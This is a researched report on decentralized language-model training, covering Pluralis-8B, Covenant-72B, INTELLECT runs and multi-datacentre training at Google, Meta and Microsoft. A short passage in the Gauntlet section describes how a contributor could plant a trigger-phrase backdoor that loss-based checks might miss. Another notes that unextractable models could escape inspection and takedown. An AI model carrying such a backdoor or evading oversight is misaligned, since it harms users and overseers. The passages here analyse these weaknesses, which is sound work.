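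Pluralis did this by restricting what the model could learn. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is sent from one stage to the next. Pluralis forced all layers to write their outputs in the same small subspace, which has about 51 dimensions instead of 5,120. Similarly, an aircraft's position normally takes three numbers to describe, but if the aircraft can fly only along one straight line, one number is enough for anyone who knows the line.

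Each layer's output matrix, W, has the form

W = ZUᵀ

where U is a fixed matrix, shared by all stages, whose 51 columns define the subspace, and Z contains the numbers that the model learns. Before sending the activations X, a worker subtracts T, a fixed contribution from each token that the receiver can look up for itself, and then transmits

(X − T)U

which is 51 numbers per token. The receiver multiplies by Uᵀ and adds T back. Nothing is lost, because the layers never wrote anything outside the subspace. The same method works for gradients on the way back.

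Pluralis calls this compression lossless, which is true of the transmission, but the restriction it relies on gives the model fewer ways to combine information. Without the restriction, a network of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion. The restriction also complicated the design. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that early versions recovered slowly from sudden jumps in the loss. Engineers fixed this by adding and rearranging normalization steps, which keep activations at a steady scale. That change pushed the layers' outputs out of the shared subspace, so the engineers had to freeze some parameters to bring them back.

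Snewin claims that the compressed design performs about as well as a standard transformer at 8 billion parameters, and that others have reproduced the method at 1 billion. Since the company's product depends on this being true, an independent comparison at the larger size would be valuable.

### The Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis had already trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way in a public run called Node-0. According to Snewin, the run lasted just over three weeks, processed 36 billion tokens and had 303 active participants. Averaging among the workers often failed, and some exchanged data with only a tenth of their peers. Agora's background averaging was partly a response to these problems.

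The new run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and the model processed 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Avraham and colleagues measured the computing used at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 used and 1/16,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

Contributors supplied 330 machines over the run, but Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time. Each machine needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a download speed of 200 Mbit/s and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards made up 55% of the machines. Pluralis excluded most data-centre GPUs to show that the system could work without them. Pluralis also ran 44 workers of its own, including all those in the first and last stages.

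| Stages | Layers in each | Workers in each | Share of computing capacity | Time GPUs were busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 from Pluralis | 10% | 87% |
| Five middle stages | 4 | 4 from Pluralis, about 12 from contributors | 70% in total | 42–50% |
| Last | 6 | 16 from Pluralis | 20% | 81% |

#### Joining and leaving

Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting those that returned. A newcomer first downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date by the time the download finished. For 400 steps, the newcomer received averages without contributing to them. For another 100, it processed texts, but its parameters still didn't count toward the averages. At about 50 seconds per step, these 500 steps took nearly seven hours. The gradual entry seems to have worked, since the loss did not jump when newcomers became full participants. When many contributors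 left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

In separate tests with a billion-parameter model, training tolerated some workers processing ten times as much data as others. It slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round of averaging, and recovered once the failing machines were gone. Agora therefore makes any worker that fails in two out of three rounds shut itself down.

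Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, but a Pluralis server had to approve every machine. The server tested the machine's hardware and connection, checked that its software was unmodified, and assigned it a stage. It then issued a temporary credential, which the other participants required before they would connect. Of the 612 internet addresses that applied, 208 got in, and the rest were turned away, mostly because the run was full. Only Pluralis's workers computed the averages, because a contributor that dropped out partway would have spoiled the round for everybody. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". It falls between distributed and decentralized training, because many parties supplied the machines but one company kept control.

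#### Speed

The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. To compare it with a data centre, Avraham and colleagues divided that rate by the combined rated speed of all the GPUs. The result was 63% of the figure for a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. That is impressive for home and office machines on ordinary connections, but the run was small. At the efficiency of the data-centre baseline, about 26 H100s would have processed tokens as fast as the roughly 100 machines in the run.

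Above the required 200 Mbit/s, a faster connection did not increase the number of texts a contributor's machine processed. Machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer than those with the shortest, partly because the distant machines also tended to have slower cards.

#### Quality

The final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compared the run with a reference model trained on a cluster of identical, reliable machines, and the reference had a slightly lower loss. This is good evidence that using unreliable, scattered machines did little harm. It is weaker evidence of how much the whole approach reduced quality, because the reference used the same compressed design and sparse averaging, and any harm from these would affect both models equally. The reference also stopped after 27,000 steps, while the main run continued to 60,000.

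Pluralis also stopped training Pluralis-8B 39% of the way through the planned 154,900 steps, which would have covered the entire dataset. Developers gradually reduce the size of the updates during training, and the loss normally falls as they do. Pluralis had spread this reduction over the full planned run, so a shorter schedule would probably have produced a somewhat better model from the same 500 billion tokens.

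### Who ends up with the model

When sites train replicas, each site has a complete, nearly current copy of the model. If the sites are in ten countries, each of the ten governments could seize a copy, and a site that leaves the run can take its copy with it.

Pipeline parallelism can, in principle, train a model without any participant holding all of it. Each worker has the parameters of one stage, while a trainer has information on how the stages fit together but no parameters. Avraham and colleagues conclude that no single party ever has the full weights, or parameters. The contributors to Pluralis-8B didn't have them, because they never received the first or last stage. But Pluralis itself did. It ran workers in all seven stages and saved their parameters to cloud storage every 500 steps, so anyone with full access to that storage could have assembled the model.

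A country's residents can also hold the whole model between them, even if no single resident does. Suppose an operator randomly assigns each participant to one of seven stages. A country with 20 participants then has about a 70% chance of hosting every stage, and its government could assemble the model by seizing their machines at the same time. A country with three participants could not cover all seven stages. Dividing the layers therefore keeps the model from individuals and countries with few participants more reliably than from countries with many.

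One patient person may be able to collect the whole model without seizing anything, by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names and keeping a copy of each different stage they receive. Copies become outdated as training changes the parameters, but the parameters change less towards the end of training and not at all once the model is in use.

#### "Unextractable" models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025), from Pluralis, proposes a defence against this kind of collecting. The researchers want contributors to share the income from a model, which is difficult if any of them can take the whole model. Their method keeps changing the stages so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together.

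A simplified case with two stages shows how it works. The first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The participants then double the first number and halve the second, giving 6 and 2. Later they multiply the first by 5 and divide the second by 5, giving 30 and 0.4. The product is 12 each time. But an attacker who copied the first stage when its number was 6 and the second when its number was 0.4 has a model that multiplies by 2.4 instead of 12, which is useless.

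Real stages use matrices instead of single numbers. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first of the next, the participants pick a random invertible matrix, R, and make the changes

V ← VR

U ← R⁻¹U

Since RR⁻¹ cancels out, VU is unchanged. They then delete R and repeat the procedure at regular intervals with a new R.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two existing models with up to about a billion parameters, and the perplexity barely changed. They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with and without the changes. The final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and training took 1.6% longer with them.

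They then tested an attack by making all the layers of a billion-parameter Llama model incompatible with one another and trying to repair the model with further training. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to get there from scratch. An attacker with that much computing would have nearly enough to train a new model. But this test had a mismatch at every layer. A model divided like Pluralis-8B would have mismatches at only six boundaries, so repairing it might well take less computing.

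#### How the defence could fail

The method offers no protection against people who hold all the stages at the same time, because those pieces do fit together. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a small share of the machines. A participant sees the random matrices used while it is in the run, which lets it align pieces from neighbouring intervals. An attacker therefore needs every stage within three consecutive intervals. The chance of managing this at some point is

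1 − (1 − qˢ)ᵀ⁻²

q = 1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ

where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is now the number of copies of each stage, S is the number of stages and T the number of intervals. With seven stages, ten copies of each and 600 intervals, an attacker with 1% of the machines has about a 5% chance. One with 5% is almost certain to succeed. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that machines get a new random stage in every interval. Long and colleagues would keep them in the same stage and make newcomers wait. Still, the protection clearly depends on the attacker being small, and a government that can give orders to everyone on its territory may not be.

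Another attack needs very little computation. If the same text passes through the model at two different times, an attacker who sees the activations both times can solve a set of linear equations to find the matrix that connects the two sets. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent. But trainers in Agora choose the texts and see the activations at every boundary, so the defence would also have to work against dishonest trainers.

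The method also does not yet fit the way Pluralis trains. Pluralis-8B used the AdamW optimizer, which keeps an average of each parameter's squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs needed to convert this average when the matrices change, so Long and colleagues used a different optimizer, Muon. In all their experiments, they simulated the participants on a single machine and left out attacks that exploit timing or other side effects of real hardware. Scrambling also does not help if the operator stores a matching set of all stages, as Pluralis did so that newcomers could catch up.

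If these problems can be solved, the resulting model would exist only while its participants cooperate to run it. Long and colleagues recognise the danger that nobody could examine the weights for safety problems or disable them, and that people who wanted to offer a harmful AI service would have less reason to fear a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, but the participants would have to agree on those rules.

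## What have open decentralized runs achieved?

Open decentralized runs have trained complete language models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet, on machines owned by dozens of separate contributors. The largest, Covenant-72B, does about as well on standard tests as models of similar size trained in data centres in 2023 and 2024. Training it took about a thousandth of the computing used for Grok 4.

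### From volunteers to INTELLECT-1

The early projects relied on volunteers. Long and colleagues describe one run in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days a job that would have taken a standard server with eight V100 chips more than three months. The organisers admitted only approved participants and assumed everyone's calculations were correct. Each machine had to hold the whole model, which kept the model small.

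In 2024, Prime Intellect released OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, and used it to train models with up to about a billion parameters, including one on machines in three countries. Later that year, it trained INTELLECT-1, a model about ten times that size.

Up to 14 servers took part in INTELLECT-1 at once, each with eight H100 chips, and Prime Intellect chose who could join. Each server took 100 inner steps, which lasted about 38 minutes, and then exchanged its pseudo-gradient at 8 bits per value. Epoch AI estimates that the exchange took 7 minutes, while *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8.3 minutes with about 14 servers. By either figure, the chips were idle for roughly a sixth of the time.

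Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. That is close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model that came out around the same time and took a similar amount of computing. But when Lidin and colleagues ran INTELLECT-1 through seven multiple-choice tests, it scored lower on all of them than LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta had released in 2023 and trained with about 40% more computing. Prime Intellect had shown that the method worked at this size, but the model was weak for its time.

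### Consilience 40B

Nous Research, another start-up, trained Consilience on its Psyche network in 2025. The model had 40 billion parameters and processed about 1.2 trillion tokens. The rule of six puts its training compute at about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times that of INTELLECT-1.

Consilience used an optimizer called DeMo instead of DiLoCo. Its machines communicated at every step, and DeMo holds back small changes until they add up, much like the error feedback in SparseLoCo.

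Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes runs on the network as decentralized, coordinated by programs on the Solana blockchain with "no human intermediary". A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together so that none of them can alter it alone. But Lidin and colleagues list Consilience among the runs that admitted only approved participants, so people can still decide who joins a run that software coordinates.

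The model scored 24.2% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, which is about what guessing would produce. It also scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on the other six tests. The training method isn't necessarily to blame. Part of the training data was computer code and text in languages other than English, which these tests hardly measure, and nobody trained the same model in a data centre for comparison. Nous Research called the run a proof that training over the internet works at this scale and said it would now move "from provability to performance". It planned to run small experiments with different mixtures of data and to further train a 36-billion-parameter model that ByteDance had pretrained.

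### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was the first run of its size to let strangers contribute. The company Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain where people earn a cryptocurrency, TAO, by supplying computing and other services. Bittensor is divided into "subnets" for different tasks, and Covenant AI's project, Templar, ran subnet 3.

According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the run started on 12 September 2025 with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. It ended with about 1.1 trillion. Anyone could take part without approval, but participants were expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the price of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour and argues that hardly anyone can join on those terms. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, develops a competing system, but the point is fair.

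#### One round

Every participant held a full replica of the model and trained it with SparseLoCo. Each round had 30 inner steps, for which the organisers allotted 20 minutes, and an exchange that took 70 seconds on average. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% in INTELLECT-1, even though this model was seven times as large.

Participants sent 64 of every 4,096 values in the pseudo-gradient, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The engineers found that packing the positions more tightly took too long. The upload averaged 0.22 bits per parameter, or about 2 GB per participant per round. An uncompressed pseudo-gradient at 32 bits per value would have been 146 times as large.

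Lidin and colleagues say that the 70-second figure assumes links of no more than 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. The figure does not seem consistent with those speeds. Uploading 2 GB at 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, and downloading the contributions of 16 other participants at 500 takes more than eight minutes. If the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast, the two transfers would take about 80 seconds in total, close to the reported time. Participants would then have needed download speeds of about 4 gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but rare in homes. People with eight B200s could plausibly have such connections, but the run would then be weaker evidence about everyday internet connections.

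#### How Gauntlet scores strangers

A run that accepts strangers has to deal with people who send junk, copy someone else's work or try to damage the model. Checking a contribution by repeating the training would cost as much as the training itself. Covenant AI's software, Gauntlet, tests whether the contribution improves the model, which is much cheaper:

1. The system assigns each participant a portion of the data. The participant trains on it and uploads the compressed pseudo-gradient.
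2. A program called the validator makes quick checks on every submission, for example whether the participant's copy of the model matches the shared one.
3. For a sample of participants, the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies the participant's contribution and measures the loss again. The difference is the participant's score.
4. The validator repeats this test with text from the participant's assigned portion and with other text. If the contribution helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score.
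5. The scores feed into a lasting ranking, which uses a rating system designed for multiplayer games.
6. The validator picks up to 20 contributions. All participants download these, average them and update their replicas.

Step 4 is meant to catch copying. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on. Suppose an honest contribution lowers the loss by 0.004 on the participant's assigned text and by 0.003 on other text. A copied contribution would lower the loss about equally on both, because it was computed from different data, and random variation would make the difference negative about half the time. One small batch can't reliably distinguish 0.004 from 0.003, so the ranking builds up over many rounds.

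Participants also rescale each pseudo-gradient based on how its size compares with the median. Otherwise, someone could dominate the average by submitting one a thousand times as large as everyone else's.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the validator used 16.9 contributions. The organisers kept some participants in reserve to replace those who dropped out. But the validator could use up to 20 contributions per round and more than 20 participants were usually available, so Gauntlet must also have rejected a fair number of submissions as faulty or suspicious.

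Measuring the fall in loss is a good way to check that a participant has done useful work, but it could easily miss sabotage. A participant could train on the assigned data and also teach the model to misbehave when it sees a particular phrase, and this extra training might hardly affect the loss on ordinary text. Averaging with 16 other contributions would dilute the effect, but an attacker with several identities could repeat the attack over many rounds.

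#### Who took part

Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 different participants contributed over the run. They counted blockchain identities, and they call the count a minimum because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner may also have held several identities, so the number of independent people could be smaller than 70.

A typical round used about 135 B200s, from about 17 participants with eight chips each. The reported batch sizes imply about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days without interruptions. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour, the accepted contributions would have cost about $1.6 million, not including work that Gauntlet rejected.

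The organisers could not know in advance how many people would take part, and participation was lower than they had planned for, so the run needed more steps to reach its target. They had been gradually lowering the inner learning rate on a fixed schedule, and they extended the schedule by holding the rate constant for 13,500 steps partway through. Near the end, the loss stopped improving, and reducing the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. A company training on its own chips also has to make adjustments like the second one, but it is rarely uncertain about how many machines it will have.

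#### What the run depended on

All participants uploaded their work to storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare, and downloaded everyone else's from there. They did not have to connect to one another directly, and the validator could easily inspect submissions there. But Cloudflare could have stopped the run by closing the accounts, at least until the organisers moved to another provider.

People in the Bittensor community had raised this concern before. Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) describes a different subnet whose participants exchanged gradients directly, partly to avoid depending on Cloudflare. But that subnet was training a model with only a billion parameters.

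Covenant-72B was permissionless but only partly decentralized. Its other central point was the validator, which decided whose work went into the model and who got paid. Participants therefore did not have to trust one another, but they all had to trust Gauntlet and whoever maintained it.

#### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open research project LLM360. The FLOP figures below come from the rule of six, and the last column gives the average score on the seven tests.

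| Model | Trained | FLOP | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | In a data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| K2 | In a data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 71.3 |

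Covenant-72B scored far above the earlier decentralized models, level with K2, and slightly below LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained with nearly twice as much computing. It did better on tests of knowledge and science than on tests of common sense. After further training as a chatbot, it outscored both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B at following instructions and on a set of hard mathematics problems, but K2 was well ahead on school-level word problems (79.0% against 63.9%) and difficult reasoning tasks (69.8% against 55.0%).

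These results show that strangers can train a respectable model over the internet, but not that the model is as good as it would have been if trained in a data centre. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in their data, training recipes and number of tokens. Most of these differences probably favour Covenant-72B, the newer model. Developers have become much better at selecting training text since 2023, and Covenant AI finished its run with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics, which raised scores on the more complex tests. A model trained in a data centre in 2025 with the same data and computing might have been much better than Covenant-72B or no better. Finding out would require training one, and nobody has reported doing so.

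The baselines are also old. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his AI research newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that people would have enjoyed using a model like this in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked dated in 2026. The model was pretrained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text, and later training extended this to 8,192.

#### What became of the project

Covenant AI left Bittensor within weeks of publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Sam Dare, announced on 9 April 2026 that it could no longer build there. He alleged that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, really controlled the network and had punished the company. Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 15% of its value before partly recovering.

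The dispute was largely about money. Covenant AI accused Steeves of suspending its subnet's "emissions", the new tokens that pay participants, and of selling tokens to pressure the company. Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). It is unclear who was right, but a dispute between two organisations was enough to separate the largest permissionless run from the network that had paid for it.

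Covenant AI said it would continue its training work elsewhere. It had already published the model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone use them, so people could use the model without relying on either side.

Subnet 3 continued under new management as Teutonic, which works more like a contest than a joint run. Participants separately train and submit complete models. A validator compares each challenger with the current champion on 10,000 text samples, and whoever has the lowest loss receives all of the subnet's rewards. The contest began on 13 April 2026 with a model of 0.9 billion parameters, and TAO Daily, a site that promotes Bittensor, quotes the developer as aiming for a trillion. The project has since released its first model, *Teutonic-I*, but according to its documentation, nobody has independently reproduced the model's benchmark scores. The starting point for its successor,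 *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, has about 110 billion parameters, which were still set to random values in a copy from August 2026.

### INTELLECT-2 and reinforcement learning

More than 800 machines took part in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 (2025), far more than in any of these pretraining runs, because it used reinforcement learning, which is much easier to spread over the internet than pretraining.

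Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, mostly to improve a model's reasoning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a question in mathematics, and a program scores each one automatically. Training then changes the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the work lies in generating the attempts, and three features make that work easy to share out:

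- **The messages are small.** A machine that generates attempts sends back text and no gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, while a gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 64 GB, more than a million times as large.
- **The machines work independently.** They never need one another's results, so a slow one delays nobody else.
- **The model can be slightly out of date.** Machines still have to download new parameters from time to time, but training works when the attempts come from a version two to five steps old. They can keep generating text while the new version arrives.

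In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect increased the share of work that outsiders could do by filtering the model's attempts at problems. An attempt's score matters only relative to other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. Prime Intellect discarded those groups and generated more attempts. As a result, the contributors' machines used four times as much computing as the machines that updated the parameters.

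INTELLECT-2's approach has limits as a way around big data centres. The run started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Alibaba had already paid for pretraining. A separate set of machines still calculated the updates. Prime Intellect then trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster. Epoch AI thinks the success of the INTELLECT-3 run prepares the way for bigger decentralized ones. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that Prime Intellect, which has more experience with decentralized training than almost anyone, found a single cluster more practical.

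### Claims of larger models

Several projects have announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of what a run achieved. A developer can set up a model of any size that the machines can hold, train it for an hour and stop. Training it fully takes months and money, so the number of tokens it was trained on matters just as much.

#### DiLoCoX-107B

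In March 2026, a few days after Covenant-72B made headlines, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a larger model eight months earlier. It had worked with the telecoms company China Mobile to develop DiLoCoX-107B, a system and model with 107 billion parameters. 0G Labs claims that the system communicates 357 times as efficiently as ordinary data parallelism over connections of 1 gigabit per second.

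That figure describes how well the system communicates. It is plausible given what DiLoCo and its successors can do, but it is not evidence that a model was fully trained. To match the compute used to train Covenant-72B, a model with 107 billion parameters would have to process about 740 billion tokens. In a later comparison of the two projects, 0G itself lists DiLoCoX as a "general training framework" and Covenant-72B as a "single model training run".

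0G Labs also calls the research peer-reviewed, but cites a preprint server, which doesn't peer-review papers. The company has promised to retrain the model in public and release the parameters and test results. Until outsiders can examine them, Covenant-72B has the better claim to the record, since anyone can download and test it.

#### Orion-100B

Macrocosmos has been much more open about how little training its 100-billion-parameter model received. It trained Orion-100B for about two days in 2026, then stopped to save money. The model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B. Cruz calls the run a test of whether the system works at this size.

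The system, IOTA, divides the model by layers, as Pluralis does. Orion-100B had 16 stages with three copies of each, so it needed 48 machines. Each had one A100, a chip two generations older than the B200. Macrocosmos rented the machines in five data centres in the United States. Compression made the activations 64 times smaller, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes per transfer. In each cycle, training took about 100 minutes and combining the copies took another 22. During the training periods, the machines ran about 65% as fast as they would have in one place.

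Cruz emphasises the cost of joining, which is lower than it was for Covenant-72B. A set of 16 A100s that together hold the model rents for about $20 an hour, and one contributor can join with a single chip for $1.25 an hour. A Covenant-72B participant needed eight B200s, which rent for $50 an hour. But the eight B200s do more than twice as much work as the 16 A100s, so a dollar bought about the same amount of training in both runs.

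Speed is the larger obstacle. The 48 machines processed about 9,000 tokens per second, and at that rate Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take nearly four years. Macrocosmos could add more copies of each stage, but it hasn't yet shown that the system works well with many more machines. It also plans to let strangers join later. When it tried that in June 2025 with a 15-billion-parameter model, overload and deliberate attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

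Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* in May 2026 that the developer Jon Durbin had used even fewer machines, training a 176-billion-parameter model across four connected over the internet. Like Orion-100B, this was a test of software, and no evidence has appeared that it produced a useful model.

### The gap to the frontier

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralized pretraining run by total computing completed by early October 2026. The table compares the main runs with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The figures for the other runs are estimates from the rule of six. For Pluralis-8B, the estimate is slightly lower than the 3.1 × 10²² FLOP that Pluralis measured.

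| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4 used | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as much | Approved contributors |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times | Anyone with eight B200s |
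| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times | Owners of suitable GPUs, after automatic checks |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times | Nobody outside Macrocosmos |

At the speed Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do all the computing for Covenant-72B in less than half an hour. If today's largest training run is above 10²⁷ FLOP, as the growth trend suggests, it takes more than two thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B did.

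The networks may also be slower than Epoch AI believed. In December 2025, it estimated that Templar, the largest decentralized network, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 the speed of Fairwater, a frontier data centre. At that speed, Templar would have trained Covenant-72B in six days, but the run began in September and was still going in December. Lidin and colleagues report batch sizes and times that imply about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 20 participants. Epoch AI's estimate therefore looks about ten times too high, and Fairwater was closer to 4,000 times as fast as Templar.

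Open projects can get more computing from a single donor than from pooling strangers' machines. Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in September 2026, using computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), 23 billion parameters are active at a time, and the model will process 18 trillion tokens by December. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

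## How far apart do companies already train their models?

Large developers have trained leading models across several data centres since at least 2023, but they rarely disclose how far apart the data centres were. In the best-documented case, Meta's Llama 4, most of the data centres were probably within about 17 kilometres of one another. Microsoft has linked two sites about 1,100 kilometres apart and describes them as a single machine for training, but it has not named a model it trained on both. Google and Meta synchronized at every training step, as is standard, and relied on links fast enough to keep the chips busy.

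### Why companies divide a run

A company with its own chips usually prefers to keep them together, and splits a training run across sites when one place can't supply enough electricity or land. Microsoft gives this reason in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* for building its second "Fairwater" AI data centre so far from the first.

According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, American grid operators need more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily accommodate one gigawatt but that five would take "some work". Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one very large customer, because demand for AI might fall or the customer might go bankrupt. Several smaller customers in different regions would be easier to replace.

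A company can generate its own electricity, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would get more than a gigawatt this way. The grid has plenty of spare capacity in scattered places. Epoch AI cites an estimate that new data centres in the United States could use 76 gigawatts of it if they agreed to cut their consumption for 22 hours a year, when demand peaks.

If a company divides a training run among several modest sites, each may get approval sooner than a giant one would. But the company then has to deal with several sets of local rules and get permission to lay cable between the sites.

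### What developers have disclosed

#### Google

Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centres, according to *Gemini* (2023). It split the model only among chips in the same "superpod" and used data parallelism between superpods, so the traffic between data centres consisted of gradients. Lockwood's *multicluster training*, an overview of such disclosures, gives the size of a superpod as 4,096 chips.

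Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with pods of 8,960 newer chips in several data centres. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The chips spent 93% of the time on useful training, compared with 97% for the first Gemini, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Both runs used several data centres and the newer one was larger, so the lower figure doesn't show that distance slowed the newer run.

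Outsiders have had to guess the distances. Epoch AI used its estimate of Gemini 2.5's training compute to calculate that a 100-day run would need 2 to 20 pods. It suspects that Google put them in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on its New Albany campus. By this estimate, the run drew around 40 megawatts, which one campus can supply, so Google would not have needed distant sites to get enough power. But the number of pods depends on a rough guess about compute, and the location is little more than a hunch.

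The research firm SemiAnalysis identified three Google sites around Omaha, about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It predicted that they would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. The buildings and fibre are evidence that Google could train a model across these sites, but they don't establish that it has trained a particular model there.

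#### OpenAI

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. Lockwood also points to an OpenAI paper on electricity use, which describes training jobs that occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid". This is weak evidence of how far apart the clusters were, because a single grid serves most of the eastern United States. The phrase also may not refer to GPT-4.5.

#### Meta

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system in much more detail. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. It used data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between sections of the same building. It kept the methods that exchange data most often, such as tensor parallelism, within a section. As a result, only 11.3% of the traffic travelled between buildings.

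The delays Li and colleagues report can be used to estimate how far apart the buildings are. In 99% of cases, a message between buildings took no more than 85 microseconds, compared with 40 within a building. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a message could travel at most 17 kilometres in 85 microseconds, and less in practice because switches also add delay.

#### Microsoft

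In late 2025, Microsoft connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles apart (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A Microsoft manager described the network as "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware", and the company says the network supports OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI team.

It is less clear whether anyone has pretrained a model across both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the work the network can distribute. Much of this work consists of separate jobs that don't need to exchange gradients. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said at the time that developers needed to be able to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". His remark suggests that Microsoft built the network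 more for future runs than for existing ones.

#### Google's Virgo network

In 2026, Google introduced Virgo, a network for clusters too large for one building. Arjun Singh, an engineer at Google, calls the idea "campus-as-a-computer" and says that training now needs more power and space than a single data centre has. Google Cloud claims that Virgo can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Google has not tied the million-chip figure to any particular model. According to IT Brief UK, the chips also connect to an older Google network, Jupiter, which can link multiple sites for very large runs.

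### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a much larger distributed run to find out whether distance would be an obstacle. It chose 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts that usually go unused. Data centres, one next to each plant, would have 10 gigawatts in total, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect them in a ring. Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare so much power, but thinks companies could find a similar amount nearby.

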